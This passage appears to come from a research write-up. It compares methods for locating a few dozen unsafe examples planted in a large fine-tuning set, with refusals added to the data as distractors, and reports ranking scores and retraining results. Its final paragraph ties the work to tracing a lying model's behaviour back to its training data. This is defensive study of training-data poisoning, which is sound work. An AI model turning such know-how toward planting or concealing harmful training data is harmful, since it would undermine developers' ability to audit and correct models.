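The comparison closest to a search for refusal or deception involves finding a few toxic examples in a large, mostly harmless training set. Jiao and colleagues mixed 66 to 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned models on the result, repeating this for three sources of unsafe examples. Each method received 10 to 30 other unsafe examples as a reference set and ranked the training data by average similarity to it.

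In a harder version, the training data also included 66 to 121 refusals of harmful requests. Developers often add such refusals to make a model safer, so removing them by mistake could make the model worse.

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the other examples. With 66 unsafe examples, a random ranking scores about 0.007. Jiao and colleagues did not run BM25 on this test. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) ran it in *Influcoder*, using Pythia-1B and one source of unsafe examples, XSTest-response.

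| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian | 0.176 | 0.152 |
| BM25 | 0.295 | 0.292 |
| Similarity of the model's activations | 0.422 | 0.404 |
| A small text-embedding model | 0.554 | 0.544 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.689 | 0.631 |
| Influcoder | 0.714 | 0.646 |
| LESS | 0.758 | 0.659 |

BM25 did far better than chance but much worse than the best gradient methods, probably because unsafe examples share a type of behaviour rather than a subject. One unsafe example explains how to convince people that the Rwandan genocide never happened. Its rarest words probably include "Rwandan" and "genocide", which an ordinary history lesson might contain but an unsafe example about explosives would not. The words that harmful requests tend to share, such as "how do I make", are too common for IDF to give them much weight. In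 the function task, by contrast, the rare word identified exactly what the query was about.

Much of BM25's disadvantage seems to come from matching words rather than from lacking access to the model. The text-embedding model also lacked that access, yet it closed more than half of the gap between BM25 and LESS. BM25 might do better on latents than on words if some latents fired on harmful compliance regardless of subject, but neither study tested this.

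Adding refusals lowered LESS's score by about 0.1 but hardly affected BM25's, perhaps because ordinary conversations already outranked most of the unsafe examples. Influcoder, a small model trained to imitate gradient rankings, scored close to LESS and took about two minutes, plus six minutes of preparation, compared with 79 minutes for LESS. But its training data included other toxic examples, and Kachler and colleagues warn that it does much worse on unfamiliar kinds of data.

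These results come from one dataset and one small model, and scores depend on the implementation. In Jiao and colleagues' version of the same test without refusals, DataInf scored 0.487 and activation similarity scored 0.657, so BM25's position relative to these two methods is uncertain. LESS and gradient cosine scored 0.724 and 0.647 in that version, and they scored well above BM25's 0.295 in both versions.

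Jiao and colleagues' results also give some evidence on whether a correction for common directions helps. Gradient cosine and LESS are similar methods, but only LESS divides each coordinate by its typical size. The table shows averages over the three sources of unsafe examples, first without refusals and then with them:

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.584, 0.466 | 0.686, 0.510 | 0.567, 0.442 |
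| LESS | 0.704, 0.515 | 0.695, 0.481 | 0.627, 0.372 |
| Activation similarity | 0.672, 0.498 | 0.759, 0.597 | 0.989, 0.585 |

Without refusals, LESS scored higher than gradient cosine on all three models, but with refusals it scored lower on two of them. The correction may therefore help separate unusual examples from ordinary ones, but not harmful answers from refusals. LESS also compresses the gradients, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the correction's effect.

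Activation similarity, which needs no gradients, did best on both Llama models. Every method in the table scored much lower when the data included refusals, which Jiao and colleagues attribute to stylistic similarity between refusals and unsafe examples. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A dedicated classifier is therefore the safer choice when the only goal is to find toxic examples.

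However, the most recognisably toxic examples may not be the ones that most affect the model. For each of four methods, none of them BM25, the researchers removed the method's top 30 examples, retrained the models and measured how often they gave fully harmful answers. Removing LESS's choices led to the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and data source. With XSTest-response and the 8B model, for example, the rate was 72% after removing LESS's choices and 86% after removing WildGuard's, although WildGuard had found the unsafe examples far more accurately. Some of the differences may be noise. On Pythia-1B, removing WildGuard's choices appeared to make the model worse than removing nothing.

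LESS's success also depended on a reference set of labelled unsafe answers. When Jiao and colleagues instead used the model's own unsafe responses to the same prompts, LESS's score for Pythia-1B on XSTest-response fell from 0.724 to 0.006, no better than chance. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients. A developer who catches a model lying would also start with the model's own output, and might need to write or collect clearer examples of the lie before gradient methods could trace it to training data.
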